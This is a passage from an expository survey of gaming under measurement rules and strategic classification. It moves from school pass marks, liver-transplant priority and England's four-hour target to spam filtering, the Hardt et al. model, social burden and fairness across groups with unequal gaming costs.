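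Teachers can also respond to a pass mark before the exam, by choosing which pupils to spend time on. If a school's reputation depends on how many pupils pass, an hour spent on a pupil just below the pass mark helps the school more than an hour spent on one far below it. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, studied fifth graders in Chicago after such a system came in. The least advanced pupils scored no higher in maths or reading than before, and the evidence of gains among the most advanced was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that where the pass mark is set determines how teachers divide their time between pupils of different ability.

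Giving more teaching to pupils near the pass mark is gaming in a different sense from adding marks to an essay, because those pupils may really learn more, and their scores would then be accurate. The pupils who lose the teacher's attention are harmed, much as discussion is neglected in favour of drill in Holmström and Milgrom's model. A density test at the pass mark wouldn't measure that harm.

### Intensive care and the queue for livers

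Before March 2002, American patients in intensive care had priority over all other patients in the same area who were waiting for a liver. The rule was meant to put the sickest first, but the transplant centres decided which patients to admit to intensive care. According to press reports, some University of Illinois patients who were officially in intensive care spent weekends at home, and one was out at dinner when a liver became available. The university eventually paid a $2 million fine.

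Patients are either in intensive care or not, so there is no distribution of scores to inspect. Snyder's *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market* therefore compares the year before and the year after a reform that stopped intensive care from counting towards a patient's priority. The new rule ranked patients by a score based on three blood tests, which are much harder to manipulate. Of the roughly 5,000 transplants a year, the share going to patients in intensive care fell from 24.4% to 13.4%, even though the average transplant patient was sicker after the reform.

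Most of the fall came in areas where centres competed for the same livers. The share there dropped from 26.8% to 14.1%, compared with a drop from 13.8% to 10.4% in areas with only one centre. The intensive care patients in competitive areas also became much sicker on average once the incentive had gone, which suggests that centres had been filling beds with people who didn't need them. In Bambauer and Zarsky's terms, this is mostly altered conduct. Except for those who were out at dinner, the patients really were in the beds, and an inspector would have found nothing false in their records.

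Snyder found no evidence that the wrong people received livers as a result. If competing centres had been pushing healthier patients past sicker ones, the average sickness of people receiving livers should have risen most in competitive areas after the reform, and it didn't. Snyder's explanation is that each centre put its own sickest patients into intensive care, so the rival efforts cancelled out and the order of the queue hardly changed. The gaming still wasted intensive-care beds, much as Spence's workers could all pay for an education that revealed nothing about them.

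Snyder compared areas with more and fewer centres, so any misallocation that was equally common everywhere would not show up. Snyder also warns that the results do not prove that competition caused the gaming, since areas with several centres may differ in other ways.

Heart transplants have a similar history. Snyder describes earlier work by Scanlon and colleagues, who found that areas with more transplant centres listed more of their heart patients in the most urgent category, until stricter criteria in 1999 removed the difference. The United States changed its heart rules again in 2018, dividing patients more finely by urgency. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) points out that a patient's place still depends heavily on the use of medical devices, not just on how ill the patient is. A centre that chooses a device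 partly to raise the patient's priority is acting much as the liver centres did with beds. But the device may also help the patient, and it can carry risks that an unnecessary bed does not.

### England's four-hour target

In 2004 the English health service required hospitals to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and it later lowered the requirement to 95%. Managers could lose their jobs if too many patients waited longer, according to *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research. The candidate here is the hospital, and the easiest way for it to pass is to admit any patient who is about to reach four hours, whether or not the patient needs a bed.

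Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used the bunching of waiting times to estimate the target's effects. Affected patients spent 21 minutes less in the emergency department. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them, as one would expect if hospitals were gaming the target. But the target reduced deaths by 14%. The Independent reported that this could mean up to 15,000 lives saved a year.

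Deaths could have fallen because patients waited less or because more of them were admitted. To separate the two explanations, Gruber and colleagues compared patients with different diagnoses. They also compared periods when wards had more or less space, since a hospital with full wards can't easily meet the target by admitting people. They think the shorter waits were responsible, but according to a research summary on VoxEU, the evidence for this is not causal. The 14% figure also depends on an estimate of how long patients would have waited without the target, which nobody could observe.

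The Institute for Fiscal Studies, in *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, estimated that the extra care cost roughly £20,000 to £30,000 for each additional year of life in good health, about what the health service is normally prepared to pay for a treatment.

Waiting time differs from the other measures because it is part of the quality of emergency care. A patient with sepsis benefits from seeing a doctor sooner, whatever the hospital's motive, whereas falsifying a family's score does not make it poorer and adding a mark to a pupil's essay does not improve their knowledge of history. By Miller and colleagues' definition, which depends only on whether average quality rises, the English target encouraged improvement. Some individual decisions were probably still gaming, such as admitting a patient with a minor injury at three hours and fifty minutes just to meet the target.

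## From spam filters to strategic classification, 2004 to 2016

Economists usually found gaming after it had happened, in records such as exam marks and waiting times. Computer scientists wanted to choose a rule in advance that would still work once people had responded to it, and they began with spam. A spam filter scores each email and blocks those above a cutoff. Providers don't announce the rule, but a spammer can learn a lot about it by sending test messages.

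### Spam as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer loses points for changing a message. Their filter, a standard type called naive Bayes, gives each word a weight based on how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, then adds up the weights. A spammer can lower the total by adding words typical of ordinary mail. In the simplest experiment, the spammer gained 20 points for getting a message through and lost 1 for each added word, so the spammer would add up to 20 words.

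The messages came from a linguistics mailing list, which had received 2,412 genuine emails and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, and all 481 once the spammer had added words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that calculated, for each incoming email, the probability that a spammer had produced it by altering a different message. The new filter missed only 93 spam messages. It also blocked no genuine emails, while the ordinary filter had blocked two, because it treated an undisguised message full of suspicious words as probably genuine. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

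Adjusting the filter prompts a new response from spammers, just as refusing everyone who scores exactly 60 does from candidates in the school example. When Dalvi and colleagues let the filter and the spammers take turns adapting, the innocent words that spammers had added became signs of spam. Spammers then dropped those words, which became signs of innocence again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two values.

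Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, avoided this cycle by having the email provider commit to a filter first. They looked for the filter that would do best after senders had seen it and responded. They also objected to the usual assumption that the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's loss is always the other's gain. A fraudster wants to make money, which is not the exact opposite of what an email provider wants. Designing a filter against an enemy who only wants to do harm therefore assumes too pessimistic a case.

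They tested the idea on four collections of 75,000 to 170,000 emails, training each filter on 400 old messages and testing it on later ones. Their best version beat a standard filter, a support vector machine, in 69 of the 75 comparisons where the difference was statistically significant, and beat a version that assumed pure conflict in 48 of 57. It had little advantage on the collection that covered only about three months, probably because the spam had hardly changed in that time.

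In Brückner and Scheffer's model, genuine senders also respond to the filter. When the penalty for changing a message was lowest, spammers added or deleted about 32 words per message and genuine senders only about 3, because genuine senders and their recipients both want the mail to arrive.

Admissions and lending fit a model of pure conflict even less well. A good student and a good college both gain from an offer, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out, and so do a lender and a borrower who will repay. In pure conflict, every candidate would want the wrong decision, so a qualified student would try to be rejected. Hardt and colleagues described the 2004 spam model as zero-sum. That is not strictly true, because the spammer and the filter had separate payoffs, but only spammers could respond in that model. A school can expect its qualified candidates to make an effort too, and can use this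 when setting the cutoff.

### The Jury and the Contestant

The model of Hardt and colleagues has two players. Jury makes the decisions, and Contestant stands for all the candidates. Each candidate has natural features $x$, drawn at random from a population with distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The true classifier $h$ gives $+1$ to the qualified and $-1$ to the unqualified. The cost function $c(x, y)$ gives the cost to a candidate with features $x$ of presenting features $y$ instead.

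Jury moves first and publishes a rule $f$, which assigns $+1$ (accept) or $-1$ (reject) to every possible set of features. Contestant sees the rule and chooses what each candidate will present, written $\Delta(x)$. The payoffs are

$$\text{Jury: } \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[h(x) = f(\Delta(x))\big], \qquad \text{Contestant: } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))\big].$$

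Jury's payoff is the share of correct decisions. A decision is correct if it matches the candidate's quality before any gaming.

A rejected candidate who stays put gets $-1$. One who moves to features that pass gets $1 - c(x, y)$. Moving is better only if

$$1 - c(x, y) > -1, \quad \text{that is, if } c(x, y) < 2.$$

The number 2 is the distance from $-1$ to $+1$. In the school example, a place is worth 10 points of effort, so one point equals 0.2 in these units.

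Hardt and colleagues define the strategic maximum as the highest accuracy any rule can achieve after candidates respond to it. This maximum can be low. If every candidate could imitate every other for less than 2, any rule that accepted someone would accept everyone. With 400 qualified candidates out of 1,000, the school's most accurate rule would then be to reject them all, which would be right 60% of the time.

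A real decision-maker doesn't know every candidate's true quality. In a second version of the game, Jury knows the cost function but sees the natural features and true quality of only a sample of candidates. Someone must therefore have collected the sample when no decision depended on those features, as in the surveys that asked adults about their parents' books.

### Why the best rule is a cutoff on cost

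The main result concerns what Hardt and colleagues call separable costs, which have the form

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

The cost depends on two numbers, $c_1$ for where the candidate starts and $c_2$ for where the candidate ends up. For books, both are the price of the books in the home, and a family pays the difference. The definition also requires every value of $c_1$ to be a value of $c_2$, so that candidates always have an option that costs nothing.

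Suppose a school counts books, at $10 each, and museum visits, at $20 each. A home with 100 books and no visits has a total price of $1,000, as does a home with 50 visits and no books. With this cost function a family can switch between the two for nothing, as if it could sell the books and buy tickets with the money. Now suppose the cheapest combination the school accepts has a total price of $1,000, and a place is worth $300 to every family. Every family that starts above $700 will be accepted, because switching to that combination costs it less than $300, and every other family will stay where it is. The other combinations the school accepts make no difference, since nobody needs a more expensive one. The school would get the same result by accepting every home with a total price of $1,000 or more.

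In symbols, the candidates who end up accepted under a rule $f$ are

$$\Gamma(f) = \Big\{x : c_1(x) > \min_{y:\, f(y) = 1} c_2(y) - 2\Big\}.$$

The rule affects this set only through the lowest value of $c_2$ among the features that pass. Jury can therefore consider only cutoffs on $c_2$ without doing worse.

Even if museum visits predicted schooling ten times as well as books, the best rule would still weight the two by their prices, and their predictive power would affect only the cutoff. This makes sense if families can trade one for the other, because they will present whatever raises their score most cheaply. It makes less sense if families can't sell their old books, because they would then pay for every increase and get nothing back for a decrease, and the cost would no longer be separable.

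Even the best cutoff can work poorly. If qualified and unqualified families have the same distribution of total prices, a cutoff on price can't separate them. Much as in Spence's model, the rule works only if reaching the cutoff is more expensive for the unqualified.

### Raising the cutoff to 70

The school in the running example uses only one feature, so it only has to choose a cutoff. Publishing a cutoff of 60 let in everyone above 50. The table shows what happens at higher cutoffs, with the same 1,000 candidates and a place still worth 10 points of effort.

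| Published cutoff | Lowest natural level accepted | Accepted | Unqualified accepted | Qualified rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50 | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| 65 | 55 | 450 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 60 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 65 | 350 | 0 | 50 |

At 70, a candidate with a natural level of 62 puts in 8 points of effort and gets a place. A candidate at 58 would need 12, which is more than the place is worth. The school therefore accepts exactly the candidates whose natural level is 60 or more, and makes no mistakes. (Someone at exactly 60 would break even, so a careful school would set the cutoff a hair below 70.)

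A rule like this, which is accurate after candidates have responded to it, is called strategy-robust. The school can explain it openly, including the reason for the extra 10 points, and it will still work. But 100 qualified candidates now have to make an effort that a cutoff of 60 didn't require.

The scores still bunch, with nobody between 60 and 70 and 100 extra candidates at 70, so McCrary's density test would show the same sort of jump as before. None of the candidates who moved up to 60 were qualified, but all of those who moved up to 70 are. The size of a jump therefore doesn't measure how many mistakes a school makes.

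### Finding the cutoff from a sample

A school that doesn't know where the qualified candidates begin can use the algorithm of Hardt and colleagues, which works for any separable cost:

1. Calculate $c_1(x_i)$ for each candidate in the sample, which is that candidate's starting point on the cost scale.
2. Add 2 to find the highest cutoff that the candidate could reach. If no features cost exactly that much, use the most expensive ones below it. Include the option of rejecting everyone.
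3. For each of these cutoffs, work out which candidates in the sample would end up accepted, and count the mistakes.
4. Publish the cutoff with the fewest mistakes.

Suppose the school has records of five former pupils. Those with natural levels of 35, 48 and 57 turned out to be unqualified, and those at 63 and 78 qualified. Adding 10 points to each level gives possible cutoffs of 45, 58, 67, 73 and 88. Ignoring exact ties, as the proof does, these would produce 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1 mistakes in the sample, and rejecting everyone would produce 2. The school doesn't need to try other cutoffs, because the number of mistakes in the sample changes only when the cutoff passes one of these five. It publishes 73. Among all 1,000 candidates, this wrongly turns away the 30 between 60 and 63, an error rate of 3%.

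With a large enough sample, the rule is nearly as good as any rule could be. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the strategic maximum if the sample size $m$ satisfies

$$2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m+1)}{m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{8m}} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{8}.$$

The formula requires about 400,000 candidates for 95% confidence of being within 10 percentage points. The number is so high because the formula has to hold for every possible population. A school with a clear line between qualified and unqualified candidates would need far fewer.

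The sample size the algorithm needs doesn't depend on how complicated the true classifier is. The algorithm works even when true quality follows a pattern that no efficient program could learn, because the guarantee only compares it with other rules that face the same gaming, and all of those amount to cutoffs. Gaming makes the best rule easier to find by leaving fewer rules worth considering, though that rule may still be wrong about many candidates.

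### Why other costs are harder

Candidates often have several ways to raise a score. A family might buy books or hire a tutor, whichever is cheaper. When candidates have $k$ such ways, each with a separable cost, the best rule requires them to pass $k$ cutoffs. Hardt and colleagues extended their algorithm to this case, but the extended version's running time grows like $m^k$. Any cost function on a finite population can be written in this form, though $k$ may be very large.

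They also proved that, for arbitrary costs, finding the best rule to high precision is NP-hard, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution. This holds even if Jury knows everyone's true quality and the costs behave like ordinary distances.

The problem is hard because accepting a profile lets in everyone who can imitate it. In the proof, a candidate gives up either 1.5 to change profiles, which is worthwhile, or 2.5, which isn't, so each candidate can reach only a fixed set of profiles. Jury wants to accept profiles that many qualified candidates can reach and few unqualified ones can. It can't judge each profile separately, because two profiles may let in the same unqualified candidates, and once Jury has accepted one, accepting the other does less harm.

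The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a population of candidates. The puzzle has a number of clauses, each offering three conditions, and the solver must pick one condition from every clause without contradicting themselves. For every pair of clauses, the population has a group of qualified candidates. They can imitate any profile that stands for two compatible conditions, one from each clause. Each condition also has its own group of unqualified candidates, who can imitate every profile that includes it. (A huge unqualified group can imitate the qualified groups' own profiles, so Jury can't simply accept those.)

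With three clauses there are three qualified groups, each with a weight of 2. Each unqualified group has a weight of 5/3. If Jury can reach all the qualified groups using only three conditions, it admits a qualified weight of 6 and three unqualified groups with a total weight of 5, which is slightly better than rejecting everyone. If it needs a fourth condition, the unqualified weight rises to 6⅔, and Jury does better by rejecting everyone. Three conditions are enough only if the puzzle has a solution, so anyone who could always find the best rule could also solve the puzzle.

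An efficient method might still find a rule within, say, one percentage point of the best, because the theorem rules out efficient methods only at a precision that becomes finer as the population grows.

### A test on Brazilian review spam

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. They used the 15 most informative of 60 recorded features and roughly estimated the cost to a spammer of changing each one. They set a cost of 1 per standard deviation for removing links or phone numbers, because the message then stops bringing in business, and for gaining followers, which is also hard. Adding words is easy, so they set its cost at 0.1. They described the exact values as "rather arbitrary".

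The researchers simulated spammers by calculating their best response to each filter, and deliberately gave their own algorithm the wrong costs for changing each feature. In one test, the vector of assumed costs was about 23 degrees from the true one, and the true cost could include an extra term that the algorithm ignored. The algorithm still classified reviews more accurately than a support vector machine, even when spammers would make only small changes. The paper gives the accuracies only in plots, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

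They also mixed the support vector machine's weights into the assumed costs, and this hybrid was more accurate over a wide range of conditions. At one extreme of the mixture, the hybrid was the ordinary filter with its cutoff moved, like the school's change from 60 to 70. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep an existing scoring system. The experiment is weaker evidence about real spammers, who may not respond as the model predicts.

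### Which rules can a decision-maker learn?

Later theorists asked when a limited sample is enough to find a good rule if costs are not separable. Without gaming, a decision-maker can learn from a finite sample if and only if the set of possible rules has a finite VC dimension. This measure of the rules' flexibility is the largest number of candidates for which the rules can produce every combination of acceptances and rejections. Cutoffs on a single score have a VC dimension of 1, because a cutoff can be set to accept or reject any one candidate, but no cutoff accepts the lower-scoring of two candidates and rejects the higher-scoring one.

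Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, defined a strategic VC dimension, which counts the ways of sorting candidates after they have responded. They also let candidates differ in how much they want to be accepted, and some may prefer rejection. Early in the Covid pandemic, for example, some low-paid workers without leave preferred not to be tested. If the strategic VC dimension is $d$, the sample needed is at most a constant times

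$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With separable costs, $d$ is at most 2 for any set of rules the decision-maker starts with, and at most 1 if everyone wants acceptance equally. Linear rules compare a weighted sum of features with a cutoff. If everyone faces the same costs and those costs behave like distances, the strategic VC dimension of linear rules on $n$ features is $n + 1$, the same as without gaming. But if costs can differ between candidates, the dimension can be infinite with only two features. In the proof, the region of features each candidate can reach is shaped so that, for any group of candidates, some line accepts exactly that group.

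Even with a big enough sample, a computer may be unable to find the rule. Sundaram and colleagues studied cases where some linear rule would make no mistakes on the sample. If everyone faces the same costs, finding such a rule is easy when every unqualified candidate wants acceptance at least as much as any qualified one, but NP-hard when candidates' preferences can follow any pattern.

*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) showed that when each candidate has at most $k$ possible moves, any set of rules that is learnable without gaming is still learnable with it, and the sample only has to grow by a factor of about $\log k$. This result assumes that the decision-maker knows the possible moves and that the sample contains candidates' features from before any gaming.

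When the feature is a number on a continuous scale, a candidate has infinitely many possible moves, and the guarantee can fail completely. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) constructed a set of rules on a single number whose VC dimension is 1 before candidates respond and infinite afterwards. The table shows a small version with four rules and two candidates, at 1⅓ and 2⅓, who can each move by up to ⅓.

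| Scores that the rule accepts | Candidate at 1⅓ | Candidate at 2⅓ |
|---|---|---|
| none | rejected | rejected |
| 1.1 | accepted | rejected |
| 2.01 | rejected | accepted |
| 1.11 and 2.11 | accepted | accepted |

No score passes under more than one rule, so without gaming a single accepted example would identify the right rule. Once candidates can move, the candidate at 1⅓ can reach 1.1 and 1.11 equally well, so the decimals no longer help identify the rule. The four rules now accept and reject the two candidates in all four possible combinations. Adding more rules and candidates makes the dimension arbitrarily large, and a more elaborate version makes it infinite no matter how short a distance candidates can move.

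No school would accept 1.11 and reject 1.12. Filmus and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if fixed formulas, built from arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and comparisons, describe both the rules and the candidates' possible moves. A candidate is accepted if some score is both within reach and acceptable, and that condition is another formula of the same kind. The result covers linear rules, decision trees, many neural networks and most standard ways of measuring distance. It allows some candidates to move further than others, as long as a formula determines how far. It excludes moves that follow an endlessly repeating pattern, and in its most general form it doesn't specify how large the sample must be.

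### Learning one candidate at a time

A lender usually revises its rule as applications come in, and it sees the features applicants present rather than their unaltered ones. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, studied a lender that draws each rule at random and shows it to the applicant, who then responds. They measured regret, which is how many more mistakes the lender makes than the best single rule chosen in hindsight would have made.

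With $T$ applicants and $N$ possible rules, their method keeps the expected regret to around $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, the best possible rate even without gaming. The previous bound was around $T^{3/4}(\ln(TN))^{1/4}$. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the bound for 10,000 applicants and 100 rules from about 1,930 extra mistakes to about 215.

The method occasionally accepts everyone. Applicants then have no reason to change their features, so the lender sees the natural ones and can work out how each of its rules would have performed. Hutton and colleagues improved on earlier work by also learning from rejections. An applicant changes features only when the change will secure acceptance, so a rejected applicant must have presented natural features. Without the option of accepting everyone, a lender restricted to the original rules can face regret that grows with $N$ instead of its logarithm.

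When one of the rules makes no mistakes, drawing rules at random can reduce errors among early applicants, but in the worst case it gives little or no advantage in the long run. The lender must also know which changes applicants can make and learn the true quality of every applicant, including those it rejects. Real lenders rarely find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Assumptions that later work drops

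The school's cutoff of 70 was perfect because the example satisfied several assumptions of the model. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which is about the risk of being audited, cites work that drops each of the following:

- **Known and equal costs.** The school has to know how far candidates will go, and a wrong estimate puts the cutoff in the wrong place. The distance must also be the same for everyone. If each point takes some candidates twice as much effort, a cutoff of 70 shuts out those among them who start between 60 and 65, although they are qualified.
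- **Full knowledge of the rule.** Candidates know exactly where the cutoff is. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) considers people who know only a range and plan for the worst. Told that the cutoff is somewhere between 60 and 70, they respond as if it were 70.
- **Perfect best response.** Every candidate judges the costs correctly and stops exactly at the line. A real candidate might misjudge the effort and end up at 68, having worked for nothing.
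- **Fixed true quality.** Candidates who raise their scores learn nothing in the process.

Dropping the last assumption changes which rules a decision-maker can learn, as well as which are best. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) gives an example in which a finite sample is enough if candidates only game the rule, but no amount of data can guarantee an error below 1/16 if they really improve. For linear rules, by contrast, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* proves that the sample needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. But the proof assumes that the decision-maker can find out whether each person in the sample would be qualified after responding to any rule it might publish, whereas a school normally sees how candidates turn out only under the rule it used.

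## Who pays when the cutoff is raised

When the school raised its cutoff from 60 to 70, it stopped making mistakes, but its candidates put in as much total effort as before. At either cutoff, 100 people raise their scores by an average of 5 points, for a total of 500 points of effort, or half a point for each of the 1,000 candidates. But at 70 the effort comes from qualified candidates, who would have won places at the lower cutoff without raising their scores.

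A quarter of the 400 qualified candidates now pay 5 points on average, so the average cost across all 400 has risen from 0 to 1.25 points. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this average the social burden. For a rule $f$ they define it as

$$\mathcal{B}_+(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' :\, f(x') = 1} c(x, x') \;\Big|\; y = 1\Big].$$

The minimum is the lowest cost at which a candidate with natural features $x$ can get accepted, and the condition $y = 1$ restricts the average to qualified candidates. Milli and colleagues leave out unqualified candidates partly because acceptance may not benefit them. For example, a borrower who is going to default may be better off without the loan.

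The definition of burden includes the effort qualified candidates would need to reach the cutoff, even if they decide not to try. At a cutoff of 75, a qualified candidate at 62 gives up because a place isn't worth 13 points of effort to them, but those points still count towards the burden.

| Published cutoff | Mistakes | Effort by unqualified candidates | Effort by qualified candidates | Social burden |
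|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 50 | 375 | 125 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 500 | 1.25 |
| 75 | 50 | 0 | 500 | 2.81 |

Each one-point increase in the cutoff requires more extra effort from qualified candidates than the one before. Going from 60 to 61 keeps out 10 unqualified candidates and adds 5 points of effort in total for the qualified. Going from 69 to 70 also keeps out 10 but adds 95 points of effort, because nearly 100 qualified candidates have to raise their scores by another point. A school that stopped at 65 instead of 70 would avoid half as many mistaken admissions while adding a quarter as much effort for qualified candidates.

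### Accuracy against burden

Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds well beyond the example, given an assumption about the cost of changing features. Let $\ell(x)$ be the probability that someone with natural features $x$ is qualified. They assume that switching to features with the same or a lower probability costs nothing, while switching to features with a higher probability always costs something, and costs more the larger the increase. They illustrate this by noting that it is harder to pay back loans than to go bankrupt.

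As with separable costs, every rule then works like a cutoff, here on $\ell(x)$. If nobody gamed, the most accurate cutoff would be 0.5, which accepts everyone who is more likely than not to be qualified. With gaming, the most accurate cutoff is higher, just as the school's was 70 instead of 60, and the burden rises as the cutoff moves up to it. So any rule that is more accurate than the 0.5 cutoff also imposes a higher burden. Past the most accurate cutoff, accuracy falls and the burden keeps rising, as happens at 75 in the example.

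The theorem doesn't determine how far to raise the cutoff. Most earlier work considered only the two extremes, where the decision-maker either ignores gaming or eliminates its effects entirely. Milli and colleagues think many decision-makers should choose a cutoff in between, or start low and raise it gradually while people are still learning how to game it. As an example of such learning, they mention self-published romance writers who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's recommendations.

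A school that can't commit itself to a rule may also settle on a cutoff between 60 and 70. At a cutoff of 60, most people scoring exactly 60 would be unqualified, so the school would be tempted to break its promise to admit them. At 65, half of those who moved up are qualified, so the school has nothing to gain by refusing them. The same is true of every cutoff from 65 to 70. These cutoffs are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side would want to change its choice given what the other is doing. The lowest of them imposes a quarter of the burden of the most accurate rule.

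The cost assumption is strong because it implies that two sets of features that predict quality equally well must be equally hard to reach. It fails for a school that counts books and also sets a supervised exam, because the exam is harder to game. By dropping the book count, the school might make fewer mistakes and save qualified families the price of the books.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* gives an example in which accuracy and social burden both improve. The decision-maker announces several possible rules and keeps secret which one it will use, so a cautious candidate changes their features only if they can satisfy every rule. In a simulation with two features, a single published rule designed to withstand gaming was 88.4% accurate. With three possible rules, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the social burden fell. Adding rules to an existing list can only make passing harder, but here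 the decision-maker could also choose a better rule to go with the list. The simulated candidates always prepared for the least favorable rule, whereas real ones might gamble on satisfying only some of them.

The average burden also hides large differences between nearly identical candidates. At a cutoff of 70, a candidate at 60.1 adds 9.9 points to their score and gets a place, while one at 59.9 adds none and is rejected. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that any fixed cutoff that distinguishes between candidates creates a jump like this. Their remedy is to draw the cutoff at random. If the school drew it evenly between 65 and 75, and candidates responded to the number drawn, the candidate at 59.9 would get a place 49% of the time and the one at 60.1, 51%. But the school would make 25 mistakes on average instead of none.

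### The credit-score experiment

The burden can also fall more heavily on one group than another. Milli and colleagues call this difference the social gap, and show that it can arise even when raising a score by one point is equally hard for everyone. It is enough that the qualified members of one group have lower scores. For example, an employer may treat grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. Careful applicants who learned English as a second language will then score lower than equally careful native speakers.

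If each point costs a candidate a fixed $\alpha$, raising the cutoff by one point adds $\alpha$ to the cost for every qualified person below it. Suppose 30% of qualified people in one group are below the cutoff, and 15% in the other. Raising the cutoff by one point then adds $0.30\alpha$ to the first group's burden and $0.15\alpha$ to the second's, so the gap widens by $0.15\alpha$.

To see whether real scores fit this pattern, Milli and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically required a score of 58 on this scale for their best interest rates. Among borrowers who repaid, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and at every possible cutoff, the share of Black borrowers who fell below it was at least as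 large as the share of white borrowers who did.

The researchers then calculated the social gap at cutoffs from 0 to 100 for several values of $\alpha$. The gap grew with the cutoff in every case, and faster when $\alpha$ was larger. It grew faster still when they assumed that each point was harder for Black borrowers to gain. They thought this assumption plausible because one way to improve a score is to earn more and pay off debt, and Black workers earn less on average.

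The difference in scores was measured, but the money or effort needed to raise a score was assumed, and the size of the gap in burden depends on that assumption. Nobody observed a borrower trying to raise a score. The scores also came from people whose loans already depended on them, so they weren't the scores those people would have had without that incentive. The experiment is good evidence that creditworthy Black borrowers would have to do more than creditworthy white borrowers to meet a higher cutoff, but it doesn't show how much more money or effort they would need.

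### Two groups with different costs

When one group can raise its scores more easily than another, the decision-maker also makes different mistakes about each group. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies this problem when the decision-maker must publish one rule for everybody. Its main example is the SAT, the American college entrance test, for which richer families can pay for coaching and repeat attempts.

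Suppose that half of the school's 1,000 candidates need 1 unit of effort to gain each point, as before, and the other half need 2. Both groups have the same spread of natural levels, and every candidate would put in up to 10 units of effort for a place. The first group can therefore raise their scores by up to 10 points, and the second by only 5. A cutoff of 70 would be perfect for the first group, and a cutoff of 65 for the second.

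| Published cutoff | Unqualified low-cost candidates accepted | Qualified high-cost candidates rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 67 | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| 70 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Cutoffs outside this range produce more mistakes. Within it, all wrongly accepted candidates come from the low-cost group, and all wrongly rejected candidates come from the high-cost group. Hu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any sensible cutoff, however the decision-maker weighs the two types of mistake. With linear costs, it also holds when candidates can alter several features.

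The school makes 25 mistakes at any cutoff from 65 to 70, so accuracy gives it no reason to prefer one over another. The qualified candidates would much prefer 65, where all of them get in and both groups bear a quarter of the burden they would bear at 70. The tie depends on each point costing the same as the last. If points get cheaper higher up the scale, the most accurate choice is the lowest cutoff in the range, and the errors are all wrongful acceptances. If points get more expensive, the highest is best, and the errors are all wrongful rejections. (Hu and colleagues prove this for two groups of equal size with evenly spread natural levels and proportional costs, where both types of mistake count equally.)

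Acceptance rates alone don't show the whole difference between the groups. At a cutoff of 65, the school accepts every qualified candidate from both, but the social burden is 0.31 units in the low-cost group and 0.63 in the other. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the same point about a common fairness test, which requires only that qualified people in each group have the same chance of acceptance.

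Separate cutoffs of 70 and 65 would eliminate all the mistakes, but a decision-maker can rarely apply different rules to different groups, especially where the law protects them. *Unfairness Despite Awareness* (2021) proves that when a single rule with a built-in fairness requirement is more selective than an ordinary rule, there are always some manipulation costs at which gaming makes it less fair than the ordinary one. In the model in *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), keeping the fairness requirement secret leads the decision-maker to accept fewer qualified candidates and makes both groups spend more on gaming.

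### A subsidy that hurts both groups

If unequal costs cause the problem, the obvious remedy is to subsidize the group that pays more. Suppose the school has published a cutoff of 65 and now offers to pay half of the high-cost group's expenses. Every candidate then pays 1 unit per point, so the school can raise the cutoff to 70 and make no mistakes.

No candidate gains when the cutoff rises from 65 to 70. Even with the subsidy, a high-cost candidate at 62 pays 8 units to reach the cutoff instead of 6, and one at 67 pays 3 instead of nothing. In the low-cost group, a candidate at 62 pays 8 units instead of 3, and the unqualified candidates between 55 and 60 lose their places. The school gains only if avoiding 25 mistakes is worth the 250 units it spends on the subsidy.

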